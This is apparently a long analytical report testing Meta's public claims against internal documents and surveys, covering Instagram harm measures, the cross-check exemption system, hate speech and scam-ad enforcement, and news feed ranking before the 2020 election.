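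The researchers also surveyed a holdout group of users who had deliberately not been given the well-being features from the previous six months. The sample was large enough to detect a one-percentage-point difference between this group and other users. People with the new features were less likely to report disturbing images or trouble posting, and more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. The deck mentions no other significant differences. The researchers could make this comparison only for issues that a team had been working on, and on most of those, six months of work had made no difference that users noticed.

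### What users reported

In the full sample, 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week. Roughly half of the issues are harms in the ordinary sense, such as bullying, hate speech, self-harm content and unwanted sexual advances. The others include seeing too many ads, having the app crash and feeling that too few people see one's posts. Among people who had experienced each issue, too many ads was the one they ran into most often. It is therefore too strong to quote the 51.6% as the share of users who were harmed, as people often do, or to describe it as "a bad or harmful experience", as Béjar's own email did.

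The 51.6% figure is too low in another respect, because nobody answered questions about all 22 issues. Someone who was bullied that week, but whose five questions were about other issues, may have counted as having had no bad experience. The figure is best read as a sign that annoyance and distress are common on Instagram, and the rates for individual issues are much more informative.

Younger users reported more problems. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 54.1% reported at least one issue, as did 57.3% of 16- and 17-year-olds, compared with 31.2% of people aged 45 and over. The youngest group had the highest rate for eight of the 22 issues.

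These age figures are less reliable than the overall result because researchers knew the ages of only 67.5% of respondents. Age was the final question, and people who had reported a problem had to answer all the follow-up questions first. If they were more likely than other respondents to quit before the end, the rates for every age group are somewhat too low.

The breakdown by age also produced the best-known error in the results, the 24.4% figure for unwanted advances to 13- to 15-year-olds, which the research team later revised to 13%. Béjar explains that the first figure left out teenagers who had had no bad experience, so 24.4% was the share among those who had reported at least one. Multiplying it by the 54.1% who had reported one gives 13.2%, which matches the revision.

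The other two teenage figures in his email have the same flaw. The table applies the same correction to them.

| What 13- to 15-year-olds reported for the past week | Figure in the email | Share of the whole age group |
|---|---|---|
| Someone bullied them | 21.8% | about 12% |
| They felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | about 21% |
| They received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% |

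The deck's separate results for boys and girls support these estimates. In this age group, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls had been bullied, and 14.6% of boys and 27.4% of girls had felt worse about themselves. So the email overstated all three problems nearly twofold, though the corrected numbers are still high for a single week.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, also objected that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted advance (afridaynews, 2023). The worldwide sample is a good reason not to quote 13% as the rate for American teenagers. The wording was also imprecise, since the question asked whether people had ever received "unwanted sexual advances", which could cover anything from a clumsy compliment to a naked photograph. But recipients know better than any reviewer whether an advance was unwanted, so the answers are good evidence of how many teenagers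 had such an experience, though they reveal little about how serious each one was.

Across the whole sample, including adults, 93.8% of unwanted advances came from strangers and 68.6% arrived in direct messages. Meta's prevalence figures exclude private conversations, so they would leave out most of these incidents even if reviewers made no mistakes.

### How both figures can be true

Bullying can make up a tiny share of views and still reach a large share of people, because each person sees many posts. Suppose that 0.05% of views show rule-breaking bullying and that someone sees 1,000 posts in a week. Each view has a 99.95% chance of being free of bullying, so the chance that all 1,000 are free of it is 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or about 61%. That leaves a 39% chance of seeing bullying at least once that week.

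If prevalence is p and a person has N views, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a prevalence of 0.05%, someone who sees 100 Instagram posts a week has a 5% chance of at least one exposure that week, while someone who sees 3,000 has a 78% chance.

The formula unrealistically assumes that every view carries the same risk, independently of the others. Bullying is concentrated around particular people, schools and arguments, and Instagram shows different users different things. In the example, the average user sees bullying 0.5 times a week. If all of those views went to 1% of users, only they would be exposed, each seeing bullying 50 times. If nobody saw it more than once, half of all users would be exposed. Prevalence would be 0.05% in both cases. Meta records who sees what, so it can count how many people are affected and how often, but outsiders can't work that out from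 the published figure.

This arithmetic shows that the two measures needn't conflict, but it explains only part of the difference between them. They also count different things. Some content breaks the rules without bothering anyone. Meta bans sexual insults whatever the intent, so the friendly greeting in its own example is a violation even if the recipient laughs. Other content is hurtful but allowed. When Béjar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars on Instagram, a commenter told her to get back to the kitchen. She was very upset, and Béjar, who had once run Facebook's safety tools, thought the comment came nowhere near breaking the rules.

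The published figures do not measure negative comparison, because it can come from posts that no sensible rule would ban. For example, a photograph of a friend's holiday can make someone feel worse about their own life.

### How few bad experiences lead to a removal

In his email, Béjar also estimated how often Instagram removes the content behind a bad experience. He wrote that 51% of users had a bad experience in a week, 1% of those reported it, and 2% of those who reported it had the content removed. Out of 10,000 users, then, about 5,100 had a bad experience, 51 reported it and one had the content removed. He gave the final rate as 0.02%, which is the share of people with a bad experience, or 0.01% of all users.

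The calculation makes the reporting system look somewhat worse than it was, because the 5,100 include people who complained only about crashes or ads and so had nothing for a moderator to remove. But even if only a quarter of the 5,100 had seen something worth reporting, and all 51 reports came from them, the reporting rate would still be just 4%.

The figures show that Instagram learns very little from user reports about how often people have bad experiences. In the BEEF survey, people most often responded to a problem by blocking or muting the account, and next most often by closing the app, and Instagram can't tell from either action what went wrong. The low removal rate isn't proof of careless moderation, since Béjar's earlier work had found that most of what people report breaks no rule. Instagram also removes a lot of content before anyone reports it, including 83.2% of the bullying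 content it took down in the third quarter of 2021.

People report more when the reporting tools suit them. During Béjar's first period at Facebook, his group worked with psychologists from Yale to redesign reporting for 13- and 14-year-olds. They replaced the word "report" with "This post is a problem" and asked teenagers what had happened and how it made them feel. Béjar told the Senate that the share who finished the process rose from 11% to 82%. With an early version of the redesign, 43% of teenagers with more serious problems contacted a trusted adult, compared with 19% with the old version.

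Those tools were gone by the time he came back in 2019. In an August 2026 settlement, Meta agreed to give teenagers a better way to report harmful content and to reply to 90% of reports within six hours, according to the California Attorney General.

### Béjar's email and the replies

Béjar sent his email to Zuckerberg late in the evening of October 5, 2021, after reading a note Zuckerberg had posted about Haugen's testimony. He copied Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and Mosseri. He had already raised the matter with all three over the previous two weeks. Several colleagues, some of them senior, had checked the text of the email.

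Béjar wrote that he believed the leadership cared deeply about users, praised the work that had reduced prevalence and said he might be wrong. He asked why the prevalence figures and the TRIPS survey results differed so much. He said nobody at the company knew how much of what people experienced as harassment or racism broke its rules, and he raised the possibility that enforcement dealt with only "a single digit percentage of what is harming people".

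He did not ask for stricter rules or more moderators. He thought that tighter enforcement would mean removing too much legitimate speech, and that people behave well at work or at the dinner table mainly because of social norms. He wanted the company to fund three pieces of work:

- finding out what content caused bad experiences, and how intense they were
- measuring how much of that content broke the rules
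- building features that would visibly improve behaviour, such as private feedback to people whose comments had upset someone

Sandberg replied with sympathy for his daughter but proposed nothing specific, according to Béjar. Mosseri asked for a meeting, and Béjar sent him the corrected figures before it took place. Zuckerberg never replied, which Béjar found unusual because he could not remember Zuckerberg ignoring him before.

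This is only Béjar's account, and an unanswered email doesn't prove that Zuckerberg ignored the subject. But the email does limit what the company can say about its later statements, because from that evening Meta's leaders had a written explanation of why prevalence might miss most of what upset users.

When the email became public in November 2023, Meta replied that prevalence and user surveys measure different things and that it acted on both. They do measure different things, and Béjar had made much the same point. Meta's claim that it acted on both is at least partly true, since it was running TRIPS continuously and tracking the results on internal dashboards.

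### Whether the published figures misled people

Meta's prevalence figures were probably accurate for what they measured, and the company was honest in how it published them. It explained its method and said from the start that the bullying figure covered only cases reviewers could recognise without more information. It now also warns in its guide to the method that a small percentage can mean a large impact.

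Prevalence measures how often people see rule-breaking content, but Meta repeatedly described it as something much broader. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compared it to measuring pollution in the air and said that it captured how often a person "sees something that is harmful". That treats harmful content and rule-breaking content as the same thing. Internal research based on data from 2018 had found that users rated borderline posts, which come close to breaking the rules, just as harmful as posts that broke them. It also found that two in five Facebook users had a bad experience in any given week.

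In October 2021, the month of Béjar's email, Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) called prevalence the company's most important metric and said it gave "the most complete picture". A year later, Meta wrote that prevalence "gives the best answer" to the question "How safe is the platform?" because it shows how likely someone is to see violating content that the company missed.

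A parent who read that next to Instagram's bullying figure of 0.04–0.05% could easily mistake the chance of seeing bullying in a single view, about one in 2,000, for a child's overall chance. For a child who sees 1,000 posts a week, the formula above gives a 33% to 39% chance of seeing bullying that week, excluding private messages and any bullying that a reviewer can't recognise out of context. Meta's survey suggested that about one in eight 13- to 15-year-olds had been the target of bullying in a single week.

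The published figures were sound, but Meta misled people by presenting them as the best measure of safety. The case against the company is much stronger for the period after October 2021, when its leaders had Béjar's explanation and the survey results, than for 2019. Meta's reply that it uses both surveys and prevalence doesn't help it much. If it needs both to understand what is happening on Instagram, then parents and lawmakers who see only prevalence are missing something important.

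Publishing the 51.6% by itself would have misled people too, since it mixes harassment with complaints about advertising. In his Senate testimony, Béjar made a more useful proposal, that companies publish quarterly survey results on how many teenagers received unwanted sexual advances, were insulted or threatened, or felt worse about themselves, broken down by age and by where on the service it happened. Survey answers depend on the wording of the question and on who is willing to respond, but Meta could have published both kinds of figure, as governments do when they release surveys of crime victims alongside police statistics.

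Outsiders can run surveys like this without Meta's help. Psychoftech's *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* describes a survey that asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about their negative experiences on each platform and was repeated a year later. Users of Facebook, TikTok, Reddit and Nextdoor reported fewer negative experiences the second time, but users of Instagram and X did not. Outside researchers can't link a person's answers in such surveys to what that person saw, but Meta can, using its own records. The 2026 settlement provides for audits of Meta, but Tech Policy Press reported concerns that the states will have to keep the results confidential.

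## Moderation claims: exempt accounts, hate speech and scam advertising

Meta has also made public claims about how well it enforces its own rules. Facebook said its rules applied to everyone, but a 2019 internal review found that in practice they did not. Facebook also reported that its software found nearly all the hate speech it removed, which was accurate but did not show how much hate speech it had missed. More recently, Meta has said that it fights fraud aggressively, but internal documents describe limits on how much revenue it could lose by doing so.

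### Whether the rules applied to everyone

In July 2018, Britain's Channel 4 broadcast a report on Facebook's moderation that described cross-check, a system that gave some pages an extra layer of review. Bickert (2018) replied for the company in *Working to Keep Facebook Safe* that it removed rule-breaking content "no matter who posts it". She wrote that cross-check served only to make sure decisions were correct and that it "does not protect the profile, Page or content from being removed".

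Facebook had introduced the system in 2013, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Staff listed politicians, celebrities, journalists, advertisers and others whose posts they thought especially risky to remove by mistake. When software or a moderator marked an ordinary user's post as breaking the rules, Facebook usually took it down. If the user was on a list, the post stayed up and went into a queue for further review. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account to the lists.

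The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021, based on Haugen's documents, that the programme had grown to at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Meta says the lists held about 660,000 users and other entities in October 2021. Some of the difference is probably a real reduction, since Meta had restricted who could add names. But Meta had also reorganised the system by then, so the two figures may not count the same thing.

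The 2019 internal review found that staff had never looked at up to 90% of the reports about listed accounts, according to the summary in the Oversight Board's *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*. The Board is the outside panel that Facebook set up to review its content decisions. A listed user's post stayed up until someone reviewed it, so an account was in effect exempt if nobody reviewed its posts. Some employees called the practice "not publicly defensible".

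In the best-known case, the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent. The images stayed up for more than a day and drew 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. The normal penalty was to disable the account, but Meta eventually told the Board that it had only removed the content. It later announced a deal with Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook.

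### What Facebook told its Oversight Board

In 2021 the Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. Facebook asked for the Board's advice on penalties for political leaders but left cross-check out of the case file. It mentioned the system only after the Board asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation, and its answer linked to Bickert's 2018 statement. The people who drafted the answer may not have known about the 2019 review, but Facebook repeated an assurance that its own staff had already found to be wrong.

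The Board then recommended that Facebook publish error rates for cross-check. Facebook declined, saying it had no way to measure the "small number of decisions" involved. Cross-check did produce relatively few reviews, fewer than 10,000 a day when Meta was acting on content about 100 million times a day. But readers couldn't tell from the phrase that the lists had covered millions of accounts. The low number wasn't reassuring either, because a programme also makes few decisions when it leaves most flagged posts unreviewed.

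After the Journal's article, Facebook admitted to the Oversight Board that it should not have used the phrase. It disputed the 90% figure, which it said came from an analysis of anecdotal cases that fell short of its usual standards. It also said that moderators were now reviewing 84% of the flagged content. In October 2021, the Board concluded that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming". A spokesperson told Fortune (2021) that the company would "strive to be clearer".

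### The Board's opinion of cross-check

Facebook had meanwhile asked the Board to review the whole system. Clegg (2021), in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, argued that a company handling billions of posts is bound to make mistakes, and that extra checks help people such as journalists in war zones and activists who document violence. The Board accepted the point about scale, noting that even if Meta were right 99% of the time, 100 million actions a day would include a million errors.

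Meta's own data partly supported its defence of cross-check. Over about a year, reviewers reversed between 30% and 90% of the initial decisions against listed users, depending on the period. When the rate was 90%, cross-check prevented Meta from wrongly removing nine in ten flagged posts, but when it was 30%, seven in ten broke the rules and had stayed up while they awaited review. Meta gave the Board no sign that it tracked whether the final decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones, so it could not show that they were.

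A final decision took more than five days on average, about 12 days for content from the United States, and 222 days in the slowest case. Posts get most of their views while they are new, so many removals came too late to make much difference.

In December 2022 the Oversight Board said it was misleading for Meta to claim repeatedly that the same policies apply to all users. Only specialised staff can apply certain rules and exceptions, such as the allowance for newsworthy posts. Posts by users on the cross-check list always reached those staff before Meta removed them, while other users' posts rarely did. In an earlier case, an exception for news reporting on dangerous organisations applied to a post on Al Jazeera's page, which was under cross-check, but Facebook removed the same post when an ordinary user shared it.

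The Board also found that cross-check was built more around business needs than human rights. Meta put some companies on the lists because of how much they spent. The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the content under review from listed users, but only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. The Board could not examine the lists properly because Meta withheld the names, citing privacy law. Clegg wrote that Meta agreed in March 2023 to carry out 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part.

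Meta also told the Board about a separate practice it called "technical corrections". These automatically blocked specific penalties for specific accounts, about a thousand times a day. Meta said it used them mainly for spam and impersonation rules, but conceded that in the past different teams had sometimes added corrections to the same account until it was exempt from many kinds of penalty.

That concession matters because it doesn't depend on the disputed 90% figure. Facebook had said that nobody was exempt, but by Meta's own account some users were, even if nobody had planned it. This direct contradiction is the most clear-cut of the three moderation cases. The evidence against the company is stronger from 2019 onwards than for Bickert's original statement, which came before the internal review. Meta could have openly defended a second check for prominent accounts, since the reversals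 show that it prevented many mistakes.

### The proactive rate for hate speech

Facebook's standard claim about hate speech covered only the hate speech it removed, so it was narrower than it sounded. In 2021 the company put its proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that it found before users reported it, at nearly 98%, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech*.

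Employees who estimated how much Facebook was missing got very different numbers. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reprints part of the Journal's October 2021 article on their work. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts that accounted for just 2% of hate speech views on the platform. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. In March 2021 another team estimated 3–5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

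The 3–5% is a share of views, though people often quote it as a share of hateful posts. A measure based on views may give little weight to posts that software deletes within seconds, because they gather hardly any views. However, the Journal also reported that employees estimated the share of hateful posts removed to be in the low single digits, so counting posts gives a similar result.

The proactive rate excludes the posts that Facebook misses, so it can be high when the removal rate is low. It can also rise while moderation gets worse, as in the table, where Facebook's software performs equally well in both periods but user complaints lead to fewer removals in the second.

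| Out of 1,000 hateful posts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removed after software found them | 48 | 48 |
| Removed after a user complained | 12 | 2 |
| Total removed | 60 | 50 |
| Removal rate | 6% | 5% |
| Proactive rate | 80% | 96% |

In 2019, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The Journal reported that this made the software look more successful in the company's public statistics than it was.

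### Facebook's case for prevalence

Guy Rosen answered the Journal in a blog post, which The Verge's *Facebook disputes report that its AI can’t detect hate speech or violence* (2021) covered. He wrote that the prevalence of hate speech, its share of all content views, had fallen by half. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, had already said a year earlier that the company's moderation system was meant to limit prevalence, Fortune (2020) reported.

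The argument is reasonable because removal isn't the only way to protect users. When Facebook's software suspected that a post was hateful but wasn't certain enough to delete it, the platform showed the post to fewer people. Suppose the 950 posts that stayed up in the table's second period would have drawn 10,000 views, and Facebook cuts that to 5,000 by ranking them lower. The removal rate is still 5%, but people see about half as much hate speech. However, the accounts that posted it go unpunished and can keep posting.

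Low prevalence doesn't prove that moderation is effective, because hate speech will be rare on a platform where few people post it, even with no moderators. A fall in prevalence over time is better evidence that Facebook's moderation was working.

But if prevalence is the right measure, as Rosen argued, executives should not have relied so heavily on the proactive rate in testimony to Congress and calls with shareholders. The rate was accurate, but it measured the share of removed hate speech that the company found before users reported it. Most listeners wanted to know what share of all hate speech the company removed, which its own staff had estimated. Those estimates came from engineers and other employees, so the executives who quoted the rate may not have seen them.

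The proactive rate has since become harder to interpret. In January 2025 Meta said it would focus its automated searches on illegal content and severe violations and rely more on user reports for the rest, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). That policy would by itself lower the rate for any type of content Meta considers less severe. Meta has also begun to publish the same kind of figure for fraud. It removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That figure also leaves out the scam ads Meta failed to remove.

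### Revenue from scams and banned goods

Internal documents give some idea of how many scam ads Meta failed to remove. Reuters published extracts on November 6, 2025, in an article by Jeff Horwitz, who had worked with Haugen when he was at the Journal. The full text is in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling, banned medical products and other prohibited goods.

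It is therefore wrong to say that Meta expected to earn a tenth of its revenue from scams. A separate document puts revenue from "higher risk" scam ads alone, which show clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion a year. That is around 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. These ads were shown to users an estimated 15 billion times a day. This figure can't be compared with the 159 million removals, because it counts every appearance of an ad, and one ad can appear millions of times.

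Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. If the software accurately rated 1,000 advertisers at 90%, 900 of them would be fraudsters, and Meta would ban none. Banning all 1,000 would shut out 100 honest businesses, which is a reason for some caution. But Meta was also more lenient with advertisers who spent more. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta would block it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active.

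Suspected scammers who fell short of the threshold had to make what Meta called "penalty bids". Advertisers compete for space in an auction, and a likely scammer had to pay more to win. Users would therefore see fewer of the scammer's ads, but Meta would earn more from each one that ran. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that in tests, scam reports fell and overall advertising revenue dropped slightly. Meta still took money from businesses that it thought were probably fraudulent, though if Stone's account is right, the penalties weren't a scheme to profit from fraud.

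According to other documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 was not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That was less than 4% of the $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from scam ads that it thought carried higher legal risk. The limit also covered revenue lost when legitimate ads were blocked by mistake. The manager in charge had written to staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails," but Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

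### Meta's reply on fraud

"We aggressively fight fraud and scams," Stone told Reuters. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", said it had counted many legitimate ads, and declined to give the corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

The estimate may well have been too high, and nobody outside Meta can check it. But executives used it as the baseline for their targets. They aimed to cut the share from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Stone's objection was to the broad estimate, and doesn't obviously apply to the $7 billion from ads with clear signs of fraud.

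The fall in user reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who get no response may stop reporting scam messages and ads. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Meta's written rules also don't cover a lot of fraud. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke its policies.

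Meta's work in China is the best evidence of how much it could reduce scams and other banned ads when it tried. A second Reuters investigation, also republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, reported that such ads made up about 19% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue in 2024. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. In a document that cited an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta then asked the team to pause. It later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

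Horwitz tested the system himself in November 2025. He used agencies that sold access to the accounts of Meta's Chinese partners to place ads offering a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He told the agencies that he meant to break Meta's rules, and none refused. More than 20,000 people saw the ads, though one test can't show how often such ads get through.

"Aggressively" is too vague to be simply false. Meta removes a great many scam ads, and some of its internal targets were ambitious. But by the time Stone made the statement, the company had limited how much revenue enforcement could cost and given up some of its progress in China, and he mentioned neither until Reuters asked. The omission is serious because users could reasonably take his words to mean that Meta bans advertisers it believes are probably scammers, which it often did not do.

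### What regulators did

According to the internal documents, the SEC was investigating Meta over ads for financial scams. A British regulator had also found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to one document, its income from the riskier scam ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement".

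The Reuters articles brought further action before the end of 2025:

- Two US senators asked the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate.
- The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December, citing the reporting. Meta rejects the allegations.
- Singapore asked for a formal explanation and said that it would widen its existing verification rules.

The European Commission had also recently sent Meta a formal request for information about scam ads. A spokesperson said there were "doubts about compliance".

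Taiwan had already gone further by requiring large platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser and threatening a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit there, so Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96%, though it took other measures at the same time. In Meta's own tests in places with mandatory verification, scam ads immediately fell by up to 29%, but its system showed many of the blocked ads to users in other countries instead.

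Verifying advertisers everywhere would prevent that. Meta estimated the cost at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, and decided to verify advertisers only where the law required it. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools.

In Japan, where Meta feared a similar rule, staff learned that regulators were judging the company by searching its public Ad Library. They identified the keywords and celebrity names people were using to find scams, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. One aim was to make scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not impose the rule, and Meta added the method to its playbook for other countries. Stone said the method was not misleading, because the deleted ads also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram. But Meta had targeted the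 searches regulators relied on, so anyone who used them to judge the whole platform would have underestimated how many scam ads remained.

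## Facebook's news feed, misinformation and political manipulation

Most posts on Facebook break no rules, so the number of people who see them depends mainly on the software that ranks each user's news feed. In 2018 Facebook changed the ranking to favour posts that people would comment on, react to or share, and said this would be good for users' well-being. Its own researchers soon warned that the new ranking rewarded anger and falsehoods, but the company was slow to adopt some of the fixes they proposed. The documents are strong evidence of what Facebook knew about the posts it promoted, but they do little to show that those posts changed people's politics. Large experiments during the 2020 US election found no measurable effect on attitudes.

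### The 2018 ranking change

When Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018, he said research had shown that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people than interacting with friends and family. He expected the change to reduce the time users spent on Facebook. Fortune (2018) reported that by the end of the month, changes to the feed had cut that time by roughly 5%.

Facebook's new goal was to increase what it called "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published the points that staff assigned to each kind of interaction:

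- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for an emoji reaction, a reshare without any added text or a reply to an invitation
- 30 points for a significant comment, message or reshare

Multipliers then raised or lowered the score, depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before these multipliers, a post with 200 likes earned 200 points. A post with 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 substantial comments earned 410, even if the commenters were all insulting each other.

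Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 users in five countries and found that they cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster.

The company also had a commercial reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. Tests in August 2018 showed that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using the service each day. Facebook was giving up some viewing time to stop a decline that worried it more. Zuckerberg left out these details when he defended the change in October 2021. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, he asked whether a company that put profit first would have accepted the loss of viewing time. But he had not denied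 a commercial motive, and in 2018 he had said he expected the change to be good for the business in the long run.

### What researchers found about angry posts

In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook's researchers that the quality of their feeds had fallen. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook executive to complain that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's videos and articles about animals did poorly. BuzzFeed had a stake in the complaint because its traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year.

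Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and found further evidence for it, writing that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". An internal analysis of 14 publishers found that the more negative comments a post attracted, the more likely people were to click its link (Subramaniam, 2021, *Here are the big takeaways from the Facebook Papers*).

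Political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. In an internal report from April 2019, two researchers quoted a Polish party's estimate that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and parties have good reason to blame Facebook for their negative posts. But the explanations were useful evidence for Facebook because they showed what incentive politicians thought the company had given them.

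Facebook's emoji reactions drew particular criticism. From 2017 Facebook counted each reaction, including "angry", as five likes, although it told the news site Mashable that year that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes internal research from 2019 that found angry reactions were much more frequent on false claims, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts.

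Facebook had not singled out anger, although the headline suggests it had. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that "love" earned the same five points and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often. Across the whole platform, "love" therefore had far more influence on the ranking. But the software ranks posts individually, and on a political post that attracted mostly angry reactions, the extra points came mostly from anger. Comments probably mattered more than either emoji, since a substantial one was worth six reactions.

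### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Staff proposed several changes. One concerned posts that travel along a chain of reshares to people who neither know nor follow the original author. The software gave extra points to posts that it predicted people further down the chain would comment on or share. Tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content.

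Hagey and Horwitz reported that Facebook made that change for political and health posts in the spring of 2020. Rosen (2021) says in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the company began phasing out the boost for political and social topics in late 2019. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", that is, if it reduced meaningful social interactions. His refusal mattered, but it was narrower than it sounds when quoted alone, since Facebook had already changed the ranking for the two subjects that worried researchers most.

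In 2018 Facebook reduced the weight of each emoji reaction in its news feed ranking from five likes to four. In 2019 staff proposed making "angry" worth less than the others, but the company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute because it didn't want to distinguish between emotions. In 2020 it cut every reaction to one and a half likes, and that September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same.

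That result is some of the best evidence in the documents that the ranking affected what people saw. It also suggests that Facebook could have made the change earlier with little downside. Because the company altered several weights at about the same time, nobody can attribute the whole improvement to the change in the angry emoji's weight.

A flaw in the scoring also weakened Facebook's efforts to limit harmful posts. When software classified a post as bad, it could cut the post's score in half. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Those posts stayed at the top of the feed even when their scores were halved.

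Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that these had been growing for decades. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the researchers' complaint that Facebook was rewarding divisive posts. The company told the public that the ranking promoted meaningful conversations between friends and family. It made a substantial omission by leaving out what its staff had learned about anger, and the phrase "a little more than likes" was wrong.

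### The 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol

Facebook prepared for the November 2020 election with emergency settings called "break the glass" measures. Some reduced a post's distribution by a percentage equal to the probability, as estimated by software, that it was hateful or incited violence. A post rated 60% likely to be incitement would lose 60% of its distribution.

Donald Trump's supporters began to organise on Facebook under the slogan "Stop the Steal" on election night, claiming falsely that he had won. Riley (2021), in *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection*, and Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, give dates for several of Facebook's decisions over the next two months:

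- On November 5, it shut down the first Stop the Steal group, whose members had repeatedly incited violence.
- On November 30, it stopped limiting posts that contained keywords about voter fraud.
- In early December, it stopped limiting posts in proportion to the software's confidence, and disbanded the 300-person Civic Integrity team.
- On January 6, after rioters had entered the Capitol, managers approved further emergency measures. Facebook also brought back limits that it had lifted in November and December.

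Facebook reversed as many as 22 measures at some point after the election, according to an internal spreadsheet that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) described. Haugen said it did so to put growth ahead of safety. Rosen replied that the company had turned off some measures gradually as warning signs, such as the number of user-reported posts, returned to normal, and had kept many others in place until the inauguration. He called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled one item in a long list of precautions.

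Both accounts can be partly true. Facebook had 63 emergency measures for the news feed alone, so it could reverse 22 and keep many. But Jackson, who investigated social media for the House committee on the attack, writes that Facebook ended some restrictions on groups after an internal study found a steep trade-off between reducing harm and letting groups grow. Rosen mentions only the warning signs. His explanation also does not easily account for the limit on posts about voter fraud, which Facebook lifted while Trump was still disputing the result.

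In March 2021 an internal Facebook task force published a report on Stop the Steal for the company's staff, and BuzzFeed News later printed the text. At their peak, Stop the Steal groups made up almost all of the fastest-growing groups on Facebook. Two thirds of the people who joined came through invitations, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. Facebook had capped invitations at 100 a day per person, which slowed the groups' growth but didn't stop it.

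The task force called enforcement "piecemeal". Moderators had judged groups and posts one at a time. Most individual posts broke no rule, so the moderators missed what the groups were doing together. The task force acknowledged that this was hard to see at the time. Most of the organisers were real people using their own accounts, and Facebook had few policies on attempts to discredit an election.

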